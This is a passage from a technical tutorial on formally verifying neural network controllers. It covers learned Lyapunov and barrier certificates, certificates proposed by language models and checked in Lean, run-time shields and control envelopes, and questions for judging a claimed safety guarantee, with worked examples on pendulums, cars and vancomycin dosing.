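On a drone that moves only in a vertical plane, a model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. The tutorial gives no other direct comparison and no absolute times, so it is unclear how far the gain carries over to other systems. One drawback, visible in the small example, is that training with two cells rejects values of a between 0.1 and 0.2, even though they also give closed sets. If the bounds are very loose, training may reject every controller that performs the task well.

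### Structured networks against a fixed quadratic

Another way to simplify the check is to choose a form that satisfies some of the conditions automatically. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compare several forms, each trained with a small ReLU controller of 177 parameters:

- An ordinary network, shifted so that V(0) = 0. The checker still has to prove that it is positive elsewhere.
- An ordinary network with negative values cut off and a small multiple of |x₁| + |x₂| added, which makes it positive away from the target.
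- An input-convex network, whose constrained weights make its output convex. The construction again removes negative values and adds a small positive term, either this sum or the squared distance from the target.
- A Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, or PLNet. It computes V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where the network G stretches every distance by a factor between μ and ν.
- A fixed quadratic function, for which training changes only the controller.

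The checker replaces the plant's nonlinear equations with guaranteed linear bounds, then uses mixed-integer optimisation to compute an upper bound on the change in V in each cell of the region. The decrease condition holds if this upper bound is negative in every cell.

The certified level set must not touch the edge of the box. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore enclose the box in a larger one that contains every possible next state, and choose a level below the smallest value of V between the two boxes. Without retraining, they then add rings to the inner box until one fails the check, and compute a larger level set.

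The table shows averages over five runs on a desktop computer. The pendulum's box initially covers angles and angular velocities from −12 to 12, an area of 576. In the path-tracking task, a vehicle follows a circle of radius 10 metres, and the box covers errors in position and heading from −3 to 3, an area of 36. All runs succeeded except one pendulum run with the input-convex network and squared distance. The average area includes that run as zero, but the average time excludes it.

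| Form of V | Pendulum: area before and after enlarging | Pendulum: time | Path tracking: area before and after enlarging | Path tracking: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 40 and 194 | 243 s | 9.8 and 16.0 | 135 s |
| Ordinary network, positive by construction | 25 and 112 | 274 s | 7.4 and 8.6 | 141 s |
| Input-convex, plus absolute values | 50 and 256 | 239 s | 8.7 and 13.0 | 107 s |
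| Input-convex, plus squared distance | 34 and 212 | 359 s | 9.3 and 16.2 | 156 s |
| PLNet | 132 and 821 | 259 s | 13.6 and 24.2 | 156 s |
| Fixed quadratic | 60 and 324 | 159 s | 12.1 and 55.8 | 73 s |

PLNets certified by far the largest area on the pendulum. They also passed the formal check on the first attempt in all five runs, while the ordinary networks needed between five and ten attempts on average. On the path-tracking task, PLNets certified slightly more area than the fixed quadratic before the enlargement, but less than half as much after it. The quadratic was also the fastest on both systems, and its initial areas were larger than the averages for every neural form except the PLNet, so a more expressive certificate is not always better.

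The pendulum is also easy to control. Its motor can apply 6 newton-metres, about eight times the greatest torque gravity exerts, so the controller never has to swing the pendulum back and forth to raise it. The box is large partly because it treats angles a full turn apart as different states.

The PLNet's stretching limits, μ and ν, guarantee a minimum size for the certified level set. At distance r from the target, V lies between μ²r²/2 and ν²r²/2. If the box extends a distance d from the target in every direction, V is at least μ²d²/2 everywhere outside it. The certified level set therefore contains every state less than dμ/ν from the target. With μ = 0.5, ν = 2 and d = 12, this guarantees a disc of radius 3 and area 28. Reducing ν to 1 doubles the radius and increases the area to 113.

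Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested five values of ν, with one run for each. A smaller ν gives V less freedom, and if ν equalled μ, V would be a fixed multiple of the squared distance and training could not change its shape. The smallest value tested, ν = 1, gave the largest areas on both systems, 1,511 on the pendulum and 27.1 on the path-tracking task after enlargement. However, they warn that limits that are too tight can make training or verification fail.

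All these areas depend on the box in which the search began. A different approach uses Zubov's equation. Its solution W is 0 at the target and rises to 1 exactly at the edge of the true region of attraction. For example, if x changes at the rate −x + x³, runs converge to 0 from every state with |x| < 1, and W = x² is such a solution. A program can estimate W at a state by simulating the run from there, so it can train the certificate on the likely shape of the region. The trained function is only an approximation, so a sound checker still has to verify it. According to Ledesma Martin and Pauli, a method by Li, Zhong and co-authors that combines Zubov's idea with scalable network verification certifies regions closer to the true ones.

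### The gap around the target

Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave a small neighbourhood of the target out of the check because the decrease in V vanishes at the target. They acknowledge that the check therefore does not prove convergence to the target, so their areas depend on further conditions about the loop's behaviour inside that neighbourhood.

Hu and colleagues try to close the gap without assuming that the plant's equations are known in advance. They assume that each equation is a weighted sum of given functions, such as x₁ or x₁x₃, and calculate the weights from measured states, actions and rates of change. This recovers the plant exactly if the data are noise-free and varied enough. If the data contain noise within a known bound, they require V to fall for every set of weights consistent with the data.

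They tested the noise-free version on two systems with three state variables each, using controllers and certificates with one hidden layer of 80 tanh neurons:

- In the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaos, the learner used 300 measurements. The solver dReal verified the Lyapunov conditions in a box where each variable lies between −1 and 1, except in a ball of radius 0.1 around the target.
- In a magnetic levitation system, a coil holds an iron ball at a chosen height. The learner used 50 measurements, and the region covers gaps within 1.5 millimetres of the 7-millimetre target. After scaling every variable to the range from −1 to 1, dReal verified everything outside a ball of radius 0.04. A final tanh in the controller keeps the voltage within its limits for any weights.

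Inside the excluded ball, Hu and colleagues replace the loop with its linear approximation. If the approximation converges, they compute a quadratic function that decreases along its runs. The curvature of the real loop can reduce this decrease, but its effect shrinks faster than the decrease as the state approaches the target, so within some radius of the target the quadratic function also decreases along runs of the real loop. If the excluded ball fits inside a level set of the quadratic function, and that level set lies within this radius, every run that enters the ball converges.

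This step needs an upper bound on the curvature, for which Hu and colleagues use the largest value found at sampled states. As with a sampled Lipschitz constant, the true value may be larger. They also sample only inside the excluded ball, but the argument applies the bound out to a larger radius. For the Lorenz system, that radius is at least 0.83, over eight times the radius of the excluded ball. dReal's result for the outer region still holds, but the convergence claim needs a proven curvature bound on the larger ball. Bound propagation on second derivatives might supply one.

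The Lorenz result also covers less than the word "chaos" suggests. With the parameters used, the uncontrolled system circles around two points at about (±8.5, ±8.5, 27), far outside the verified box. And a much simpler proof exists. The controlled equations are

x₁ changes at the rate 10(x₂ − x₁),

x₂ changes at the rate 28x₁ − x₂ − x₁x₃ + u,

x₃ changes at the rate x₁x₂ − (8/3)x₃.

With u = −38x₁, the function V = (x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)/2 changes at the rate −10x₁² − x₂² − (8/3)x₃², because the other terms cancel. This rate is negative at every state except the target, so the quadratic certificate V proves that the system converges to the target from every state under a linear control rule. The experiment shows that the neural procedure runs from measurements to a solver's result, but this system did not need neural networks.

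### Certificates proposed by language models

Such cancellations are easy to miss numerically but visible in a formula. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model as the learner. Given the plant and the property, the model writes a formula for the certificate and, if the task requires it, one for the controller. LLM2Cert tests the formulas at sampled states and sends the candidates that pass to SMT solvers, with 30 seconds for each condition. If the solvers are inconclusive, it uses Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only after a small trusted program has checked every step.

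One example has two state variables. Runs start within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe set is a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed h = 1 − x₁² − x₂², so the boundary of the certified set is the unit circle, which separates the two regions. SMT solvers proved that the controller respects its limits and that h has the right sign on the initial and unsafe sets. The remaining condition, that h rises everywhere on the circle, contains a cosine and no limits on the variables, so only one solver was suitable, and it ran out of time.

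On the circle, the rate of change of h equals

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

Since x₁² and x₂² are at most 1, the first two terms add up to at least x₁² + x₂² = 1. The product x₁x₂ is at most 0.5 in absolute value on the circle, so the next term is at least −0.7. The last term cannot be negative, so the total is at least 0.3. The language model found this proof in Lean on its third attempt, after error messages exposed a missing lemma name and a mismatched argument.

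Cao and colleagues assembled 105 problems and verified certificates for 81 of them. A single proposal without feedback succeeded on 63 of the problems (60 per cent). SMT solvers alone could not complete the proof for 22 of the 81 certificates. Lean is particularly useful near a target state, where it can prove an exact statement such as −0.64x² < 0 for every x except 0, without excluding a neighbourhood around 0.

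The structure hypothesis here is only that the language model will propose a suitable formula, and there is no theorem establishing when this holds. Soundness does not depend on this hypothesis, because the language model can change the candidate and the body of the proof but not the conditions, and the program rejects unfinished proofs and additional axioms.

However, these controllers are short formulas, not trained networks. A proof for a network with thousands of weights cannot rely on a few readable inequalities. A language model could still propose V for such a network, but a neural network verifier would probably have to do most of the checking.

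Cao and colleagues also found that the usual test problems are less varied than they appear. After removing duplicates, near-duplicates and unsuitable cases, they kept 80 distinct systems from 233 published entries, including only seven of the 29 entries with five or more state variables. Success on the older collections therefore provides little evidence about performance in higher dimensions. They added new problems to bring the number of systems with five or more state variables to 25.

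### Looking several steps ahead

A certificate that fails over one step may succeed over several, as in the K-inductive barrier certificates of Alavi and colleagues. For the earlier loop x' = 2y, y' = 0.2x, the unit disc is not closed under one step, because (0, 1) leads to (2, 0). But two steps multiply both variables by 0.4, so if a state and its successor both lie in the disc, the state after that does too.

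Runs that start within 0.5 of the origin have their first two states in the disc, so k-induction with k = 2 proves that they never leave it. The hypothesis that some disc is closed under one step is invalid for this loop, but the corresponding two-step hypothesis is valid.

The same idea works for Lyapunov functions. Suppose that after k steps, the distance to the target is at most 10 × 0.95^k times the initial distance. The squared distance may rise a hundredfold along the way, but after 45 steps it must be lower than at the start. This certificate requires no training, but the checker must analyse 45 passes through the network, and the errors of the forward computation accumulate again. A learned certificate moves that effort from the check to the search, and a small k may be a reasonable compromise. For safety, the checker must also cover the states between the first and last steps, because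 a run could collide with something and still end closer to the target.

### What limits the dimension

As the number of state variables grows, the main obstacle is usually bounding the neural controller over a region of that many dimensions, rather than the number of coefficients in the certificate. A quadratic function of 16 variables has only 136 coefficients. Zhu and colleagues certified systems with 16 and 18 variables, but their controllers were linear, so a sum-of-squares solver could handle the plant, controller and certificate together as polynomials. The systems with learned controllers in Ledesma Martin and Pauli and in Hu and colleagues are smaller, with two and three state variables, and the planar drone has six.

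The shape of the certified set matters more as the dimension grows. The largest ball that fits in a box fills 79 per cent of it in two dimensions, 8 per cent in six and 0.03 per cent in twelve. In high dimensions, a method that requires V to decrease throughout the box therefore spends almost all its effort on states outside a ball-shaped level set. It may also fail because of a violation in a corner that no certified run can reach.

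The either-or condition of Li and colleagues avoids much of this work, because the verifier can discard a cell once it shows that V is at least ρ there. With twelve variables cut into four pieces each, only 1.2 million of the 17 million cells overlap the interior of the ball, and checking them may be feasible on a GPU. But if the proof needs eight pieces per variable, about 600 million cells remain to be checked.

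## Carrying the proof over to the deployed network

A proof about a surrogate does not cover the network it imitates. In the small plant x' = 1.1x + u, the rule u = −0.5x is safe on the set |x| ≤ 1, but the network with the narrow bump, from which a learner can extract that rule, is not. Engineers can close this gap in four ways:

- They can run the surrogate and leave the network out. This is possible whenever the surrogate has a proof, but it gives up whatever the network does better.
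- They can prove a bound on the difference between the network's actions and the surrogate's. This works if the bound is small enough for the surrogate's proof to absorb.
- They can run the network behind a shield that replaces its action whenever the next state would leave the proven set. This works even for an unsafe network, but it requires a check at every step.
- They can prove that the network only ever chooses actions from a set already proved safe, called a control envelope. This requires an envelope and a network that a verifier can handle.

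### Bounding the difference

If a verifier proves that the network's action is within ε of −0.5x everywhere in the set |x| ≤ 1, then the network acts there like the surrogate plus a disturbance of size at most ε. The small loop stays in the set under disturbances of up to 0.4, so the proof carries over if ε is at most 0.4. It does not carry over to the network with the bump, because that network's error at x = 0.5 is 1.75.

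*Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) uses this idea with Bernstein polynomials, a standard family for approximating functions, and adds the error bound to the external disturbances. For one oscillator controller, a single degree-three polynomial had such a large error bound that the search for an invariant returned the empty set. Raising the degree is one remedy, but the method instead divides the states into boxes and fits a separate low-degree polynomial in each, which greatly reduces the largest error.

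The same decomposition helps tools that track the control loop forward in time. *POLAR* (2021) represents a network by a simpler function and an interval that contains the error, which preserves most of how the action depends on the state. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead uses a verifier to find the set of actions that an aircraft collision avoidance network might choose in each part of the state space. A model checker then bounds the probability of a collision.

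A weaker argument compares whole runs of the original loop and the network's loop. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) concludes that a network imitating a safe control formula gives a loop that is "close to safe". If the original loop is Lipschitz, the approximation error limits how far the two runs can differ. How useful this limit is depends on the Lipschitz constant. With a constant of 0.6, as in the small loop, the runs never differ by more than 2.5ε, but with 1.1 the limit is already 1,164ε after 50 steps and keeps growing.

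### How a shield works

A single error bound is stricter than necessary, because the permissible error depends on the state. At x = 1, an upward error of more than 0.4 takes the small loop out of the set, but at x = 0 the loop tolerates an error of 1. A shield avoids the problem by testing the action itself. At each step, the shield of Zhu and colleagues does the following:

1. It reads the current state and the network's proposed action.
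2. It uses the plant model to predict the next state under that action.
3. If the predicted state lies in the surrogate's invariant, the network's action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the surrogate chooses the action.

Suppose the current state is in the invariant. If the shield allows the network's action, the next state is also in the invariant because the shield has checked it. If the surrogate acts instead, its proof guarantees the same. By induction, the combined system never leaves the invariant. The argument uses no property of the network, so it holds for any size, architecture or output.

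For the network with the bump, the shield intervenes within the set only when x is between about 0.47 and 0.53. At x = 0.5, it replaces the action 1.5 with −0.25, so the next state is 0.3 instead of 2.05.

The shield overrides any network action that would take the system outside the invariant, even one that would cause no accident, because no proof covers the states outside. A larger invariant therefore means fewer unnecessary interventions.

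### Interventions and running time

Zhu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each of their fifteen systems, each lasting 5,000 steps of 0.01 seconds. The shield never intervened on the seven systems whose networks never failed. The table shows the other eight. Overhead is the extra running time compared with the network alone.

| System | Unsafe cases without shield | Interventions in 5 million steps | Overhead |
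|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% |
| Pendulum, 23-degree limit | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 64 | 8.7% |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 3.2% |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

The shield prevented every violation. It intervened in fewer than one in 2,000 steps on every system except the oscillator, where it intervened in almost 2 per cent of steps. Zhu and colleagues describe the typical overhead as a few per cent. The median over all fifteen systems is 5.2 per cent, and even the shields that never intervened had overheads of 2 to 9 per cent, because they run the prediction and the test at every step.

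One dangerous situation can lead to many interventions. In the eight-car platoon, the network often proposed another unsafe action immediately after a correction, so the surrogate had to act several times before the cars reached a state that the network could handle. Zhu and colleagues found that every intervention on the platoon was necessary, compared with 74 per cent on the oscillator. They attribute the unnecessary ones to the search for the surrogate, which penalised unsafe states so heavily that the surrogate imitated the network less closely.

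The degree of the invariant's polynomial also matters. In a separate test on the self-driving car, raising it from four to eight reduced the number of interventions by only 4 per cent, from 128,851 to 123,671, but increased the overhead from 7 to 27 per cent. On the pendulum, the same change reduced interventions by 24 per cent and added only one percentage point of overhead. (The paper does not explain why these counts are so much higher than in the main experiment.)

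### Networks in changed environments

A shield can also adapt an existing network to new conditions. Zhu and colleagues trained larger networks, with hidden layers of 1,200 and 900 neurons, then changed the plant or the task and built a new shield for each change.

| Change | Unsafe cases without shield | Interventions | Time to build the new shield | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 8 | 239 s | 2.9% |
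| Pendulum, 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 8,748 | 581 s | 8.1% |
| Pendulum, 0.15 m longer | 76 | 7,060 | 483 s | 6.5% |
| Self-driving car, new obstacle | 203 | 108,320 | 392 s | 8.4% |

Producing a new shield was considerably quicker than training one of these networks, which took at least 1,500 seconds. The car shows the limits of this approach, since its network had never learned to avoid the obstacle and the shield had to intervene about 108 times per run.

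Someone also has to notice the change and update the model, because the old shield's guarantee does not cover the new plant. For example, on the plant x' = 1.6x + u, the old surrogate u = −0.5x is itself unsafe.

### What a shield takes for granted

The shield's prediction of the next state must be accurate. Zhu and colleagues predict with Euler's method, which misplaces an object accelerating at 10 metres per second squared by half a millimetre in a step of 0.01 seconds. The error is small, but a state predicted to be just inside the invariant's boundary may really be outside it. A shield can allow for this by requiring the predicted state to be inside the boundary by at least a proven bound on the error. If wind or road curvature can disturb the motion, every possible next state must lie in the invariant, not just the predicted one. The simulations presumably used the same model as the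 shield, so they could not reveal inaccuracies in that model.

The state reading must also be current. In the small loop, the action 2.1 is permissible at x = −1 because it moves the state to 1. If the sensor still reports −1 at the next step, the shield permits 2.1 again, and the state moves to 3.2. A one-step delay can therefore cause a violation even though the network, the surrogate and the invariant are unchanged.

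Finally, the run must start in the invariant. The invariants of Zhu and colleagues together contain every initial state. Outside them, neither the network nor the surrogate has a guarantee, and the extracted program aborts.

### Control envelopes

A shield tests each action while the system runs, but a verifier can sometimes run the same test for all states in advance. In the small loop, an action keeps the next state in |x| ≤ 1 exactly when it lies between −1 − 1.1x and 1 − 1.1x. These limits define a control envelope, and any controller whose actions always stay within it is safe. The two-neuron controller meets this condition, so it needs no shield.

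VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, applies this idea to plants that move continuously. It starts from an envelope with a proof in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that combine discrete decisions with differential equations. The proof assistant KeYmaera X checks these proofs. They can cover unlimited time even when nobody can solve the equations explicitly.

The paper's example is a car that approaches another car driving at constant speed. Let p be the distance between them and c the speed at which the gap closes. The car can brake at a rate of up to B, so it needs a distance of c²/(2B) to stop closing the gap. The invariant consists of the states where p is positive and at least this large. Full braking is always permitted. Any other acceleration is permitted only if the car will not hit the other car before the next decision, T seconds later, and will still have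 enough distance to brake then.

Teuber and colleagues set B = 100 and T = 0.1. At a distance of 5 and a closing speed of 25, the car needs a distance of 3.125, so it is still in the invariant. If it neither brakes nor accelerates, the distance after 0.1 seconds is 2.5, less than the 3.125 it still needs. With full braking, the distance is 3 and the closing speed is 15, which requires a distance of 1.125. The envelope allows full braking here but not coasting.

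VerSAILLE then uses the tool ModelPlex to turn the envelope into a formula that relates a state to the actions permitted there. A verifier searches for a state in the invariant where the network's action violates the formula. If it proves that none exists, the envelope allows every action the network takes, and the guarantee for unlimited time carries over to the network. The verifier doesn't have to track the car's motion. After the network is retrained, only this check has to be repeated, because the proof about the plant still holds.

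The formulas contain products and squares, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a second procedure, Mosaic, which divides the inputs into regions, replaces the nonlinear constraints with linear bounds, and passes each region to an existing verifier. If the verifier reports a possible violation, Mosaic finds the surrounding region in which the ReLU network is a linear function. An SMT solver then checks the original constraints there, with only the network's few inputs as variables. This removes false alarms, so the procedure is complete as well as sound for piecewise linear networks. In one aircraft problem, it used about 19,000 queries, while naive expansion could have produced up to 39 trillion.

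There are now several ways to obtain the envelope that an envelope proof needs. *CESAR* (2023) generates the envelope's conditions automatically. In its train example, the train may always brake, but it may accelerate only if the end of the permitted track is far enough away. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) computes an invariant set and its envelope numerically, then shows in differential dynamic logic that such a pair satisfies the safety specification.

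A more direct check is possible if a suitable set with flat faces is already known. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (2023) cuts the set into pieces according to the network's structure and checks the direction of motion at the corners where these pieces meet the set's faces. In continuous time a run can leave the set only through its boundary, so the check needs to cover only the boundary and the edges of any obstacles inside.

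### Three case studies

Teuber and colleagues trained a cruise control network with four layers of 64 neurons. In 87 seconds, their tool found that the network was unsafe and chose wrong actions on about 3 per cent of its inputs. One of the resulting crashes began near the state in the worked example, at a distance of 5 and a closing speed of 25. They then retrained the network, starting about 13 per cent of the runs in the unsafe regions. After two rounds, the network was provably safe except when the distance was below 0.08 and the relative speed was small, where an emergency brake can take over.

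For comparison, they tested four tools that follow the closed loop forward in time, using 0.009 per cent of the states. Only one succeeded, and it took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving. The envelope check of the retrained network took 124 seconds.

**Aircraft collision avoidance.** Eight networks of 270 neurons each, one for each previous advisory, advise pilots to climb or descend. The envelope came from earlier work by Jeannin and co-authors on the real system. For intruders in level flight, the networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six were unsafe, each with 5,259 to 49,428 regions of violations. In one case, a network reversed its earlier advice to climb, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

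Even the two positive results are narrow. They leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", and a partial search found near-collisions for both networks when the intruder was climbing or descending. Teuber and colleagues also state this in their slides.

A network trained to steer an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind completed 30,000 test steps without a crash. The verifier still found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space and identified 72 regions with concrete violations in 4.1 hours. The turbulence was random in both training and testing, so the dangerous sequences of gusts hardly ever occurred.

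An envelope may exclude harmless actions, so a forbidden action does not always cause an accident. The structure hypothesis is that the network stays within this particular envelope. If the hypothesis is false, the proof fails but the network may still be safe, as in the search for an invariant. For the aircraft and the car, simulated runs confirmed that some violations were real.

### An envelope for drug doses

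Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, divide the work in the same way for a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The network receives the drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose every 12 hours. The envelope requires the current concentration plus the peak added by the new dose to stay at or below the limit. If the limit is 20 and the current concentration is 14, the new dose may add at most 6.

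This suffices for any number of doses as long as each dose peaks before the next is given. Earlier doses then only decline, so the total cannot exceed the reading plus the new peak. Sirman and colleagues proved this step in the proof assistant Rocq and used the solver Marabou for the remaining property, which is linear in the network's output.

But the formulas count only the doses given, not any drug already in the blood at the start. Suppose the limit is 20, the patient starts at 19, and half the drug disappears in 12 hours. At the second dose, 9.5 of the original concentration remains, but the formula ignores it and may permit a dose that adds 19 or more. The theorem as written therefore does not bound the patient's real concentration. This looks easy to fix, because the initial amount only declines and the same argument works with the full measured concentration.

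Sirman and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Rocq accepts the solver's result as an axiom without checking it, so a bug in the solver or the translation could invalidate the proof. They also used a simplified model of the body and synthetic data, and did not evaluate how well the network treats patients.

A deployed network also differs from the proved one because it rounds numbers, while VerSAILLE's proofs assume exact real numbers. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) models such errors as a game in which one player chooses the control actions and the other perturbs sensing, actuation and computation. A proof that the first player always wins covers every rounding error within the permitted perturbation.

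### Choosing between the four

| Approach | Proved before deployment | Left to run time | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy the surrogate | The surrogate keeps the loop safe | No check of the controller | Slower settling than the shielded network on all fifteen systems of Zhu and colleagues |
| Bound the difference | The surrogate tolerates errors up to ε, and the network stays within ε | No check of the controller | None while running, but the network must stay close to the surrogate |
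| Shield the network | The surrogate keeps the state in its invariant | A prediction and a test at every step, and sometimes an override | 2 to 21 per cent more running time, and the network's preferred action at each override |
| Prove an envelope | Every permitted action is safe, and the network chooses only permitted actions | No check of the controller, unless some region needs a backup | None while running, but the network may need retraining |

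The surrogate and the shield are the only options if the network is unsafe and nobody can retrain it. They are also the practical choice when the network is too large for a verifier. If a verifier can handle the network, an envelope is usually less restrictive than a fixed error bound, because it can permit large deviations far from danger.

The approaches also combine well. A verifier can identify the regions where a network stays within its envelope, so that a shield has to act only in the rest, as in the cruise control with its emergency brake. ModelPlex was designed to produce run-time checks, and VerSAILLE proves in advance that the network always passes them.

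### Monitoring the assumptions

All four approaches assume that the plant model remains correct after deployment. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) proposes that the system check such assumptions itself. The designer looks for assumptions about the environment that together suffice for the safety proof and that the system can test efficiently while it runs. For a self-driving car that must keep a minimum distance, these might concern the speed of nearby vehicles and whether people are driving them.

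Ideally the assumptions are as weak as possible, so that they hold in more situations. But the weakest set may involve things that no sensor can measure, such as another driver's intentions. Seshia and colleagues therefore accept stronger assumptions if they are easier to monitor. They also want the assumptions to be understandable to people, so that the car can explain to its driver why it can no longer guarantee safety.

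In the small loop, the proof for u = −0.5x tolerates any disturbance of size up to 0.4. After each step, the system can calculate the disturbance by subtracting 1.1x + u from the new state. If the result is 0.5, the assumption has failed and the state may already be outside |x| ≤ 1. The state is not yet unsafe, because a single disturbance would have to exceed 1.4 to take it from inside that set to beyond 2. The gap between the invariant and the unsafe set gives the system time to respond, whereas without a gap the monitor could report the failure only when the state was already unsafe.

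Seshia and colleagues reported in 2017 that their own early work could extract such assumptions in simple cases, most easily while synthesising the controller. Zhu and colleagues' framework includes a related step, which assumes that the system can estimate bounds on disturbances at run time by fitting a normal distribution. These bounds are only statistical. If the limit is three standard deviations, a truly normal disturbance exceeds it about once in 370 steps, or every four seconds at their step length. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) moves a different part of the proof, the check of a learned certificate, to run time.

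## Judging a claimed guarantee

A developer who calls a neural network controller "verified" may have proved the network safe or only a surrogate, for unlimited time or for two seconds, with or without wind. Six questions bring out these differences:

1. Which system does the proof cover: the network, a surrogate, or the network with a shield?
2. From which starting states does the proof hold, and for how long?
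3. Which plant model does it use, and which disturbances does that model allow?
4. Which assumptions did the developers prove, which did they only test, and which did they simply make?
5. What does the checker leave out, such as the time between control updates or a region around the target?
6. Does the unsafe set contain the harm that people actually fear?

The order matters because a good plant model is no help if the proof covers a different controller from the one in the machine.

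### The pendulum proof of 2019

The proof by Zhu and colleagues covers the linear rule a = −12.05η − 5.87ω, which they extracted from a network that balances a pendulum. The network itself is guaranteed to be safe only while the shield is running.

The proof holds for any number of steps from every start where the angle η is within 20 degrees of upright and the angular velocity ω is within 20 degrees per second of zero. Coverage can end just outside this initial set. For a stricter version of the task, with a limit of 23 degrees, Zhu and colleagues give the three polynomial inequalities their program uses to choose a rule. A start at 20 degrees and 20 degrees per second narrowly satisfies the third inequality, but a start at 20.5 and 20.5 satisfies none, so the program aborts.

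The plant model uses Euler's method with fixed time steps and replaces non-polynomial terms, such as the sine of the angle, with Taylor expansions. Zhu and colleagues warn that Euler's method can approximate highly nonlinear systems poorly. Their method can include bounded disturbances, but the pendulum example includes none.

Within this model, the solver proves that the invariant meets its conditions, apart from numerical error. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, a 2025 paper, addresses the related problem of rounding inside networks. Zhu and colleagues tested the network and the shield in simulation. They assumed that the equations, the mass and the length are right, that the sensors report the exact state, and that the motor responds at once. The proof also doesn't cover the motion between steps.

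A claim that a network "never failed" means little without the limit that defines failure. In the pendulum example, the unsafe set begins at 90 degrees or 90 degrees per second, so a pendulum that leans at 80 degrees forever counts as safe. With these limits, the shield never had to override the network in simulation. Zhu and colleagues then lowered both limits to 30, citing the Segway as a machine that must not swing far. On its own, the network violated this stricter property 41 times in 1,000 runs, and the shield prevented all of these violations by intervening 414 times.

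### From the model to the device

Suppose an engineer uses the rule on a real pendulum with a nominal mass of 1 kilogram and a length of 1 metre. Gravity accelerates a heavier pendulum just as much, but the same motor torque accelerates it less. Near the upright position, gravity contributes 9.8η to the angular acceleration and the rule contributes −12.05η/m, where m is the mass. Above 1.23 kilograms, gravity's contribution is larger and the pendulum no longer returns to upright. At 1.3 kilograms, it would come to rest at a lean of about 33 degrees, where gravity and the motor balance, which is safe under the 90-degree limit but not under the 23-degree one.

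A proof for the device therefore needs a margin, and its size depends on the certificate as well as the rule. The hand-made certificate E = 14η² + 2ηω + ω² − 6,800 holds only for unmodelled pushes of up to about 4 degrees per second squared, equivalent to the weight of seven grams pushing sideways at the tip. If the pendulum is 10 per cent heavier than expected, some runs leave the certified set, even though the rule still keeps the pendulum safe.

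Another set does much better. It contains the states with

|5.46η + ω| ≤ 130 and |0.41η + ω| ≤ 30

This set contains every initial state, and within it the angle stays below 32 degrees and the velocity below 44 degrees per second. Without disturbances, the first combination shrinks at a rate of 0.41 times its size per second. At its limit of 130, it shrinks at 53 degrees per second squared, so a smaller push cannot carry it over the limit. The second combination shrinks much faster relative to its limit and can withstand a larger push.

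The engineer can now allocate this margin to the known differences between the model and the device. For each difference, the table gives the push that would have the same effect in the worst case.

| Difference from the model | Equivalent push, in degrees per second squared |
|---|---|
| Pendulum up to 10 per cent heavier | 33 |
| Error of Euler's method over a step of 0.01 seconds | 9 |
| Sensor errors of up to 0.5 degrees and 0.5 degrees per second | 8 |
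| Left for wind and everything else | 3 |

The state changes too little within a step to come near the 90-degree limits, so the guarantee also covers the motion between updates. But a delay of one step between sensor and motor could use up another 18, which is more than remains. The engineer would have to weigh the pendulum more precisely, shorten the step or find a different rule. Each entry in the table also depends on a measurement, so the final guarantee combines a proof with evidence about the device.

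Some recent methods build such margins into the proof. Li and co-authors (2026) allow for disturbances, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) allow for noisy data about the plant, and Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) allow for errors in sensing, actuation and computation. All three methods still need a bound on the error, and someone has to justify that bound for the actual machine.

More complicated surroundings are harder to model. Seshia and colleagues argued in 2017 that for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to define all the relevant variables. A model that allows every conceivable behaviour of the other drivers produces so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. Seshia and colleagues proposed learning models from data, including driving-simulator experiments with people, and carrying the uncertainty in the learned parameters into the proof.

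### False readings and camera images

A sensor error that is always in the same direction can do more harm than random noise. If an attacker adds 5 degrees to every angle reading of the one-kilogram pendulum, the rule brings the pendulum to rest about 24 degrees to the other side, almost five times the offset. A shield that uses the same sensor reads about 19 degrees, which is well inside the set above, so it does not intervene.

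A monitor might detect this attack, because the readings show the pendulum at rest while the model predicts that, at the reported angle, it should be accelerating at 46 degrees per second squared. But an attacker who knows the model could send a sequence of false readings that fits it. A proof of safety under attack therefore has to specify which sensor readings an attacker can change and by how much, since a bound derived from ordinary noise does not apply.

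One can treat the reading as chosen by an opponent who may report any state within a given distance of the true one. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability suits such worst-case problems because it computes, for every state, whether some permitted sequence of disturbances can force a failure. The computation is usually done on a grid, which limits it to systems with few state variables. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this approach to controllers that do not know the state exactly.

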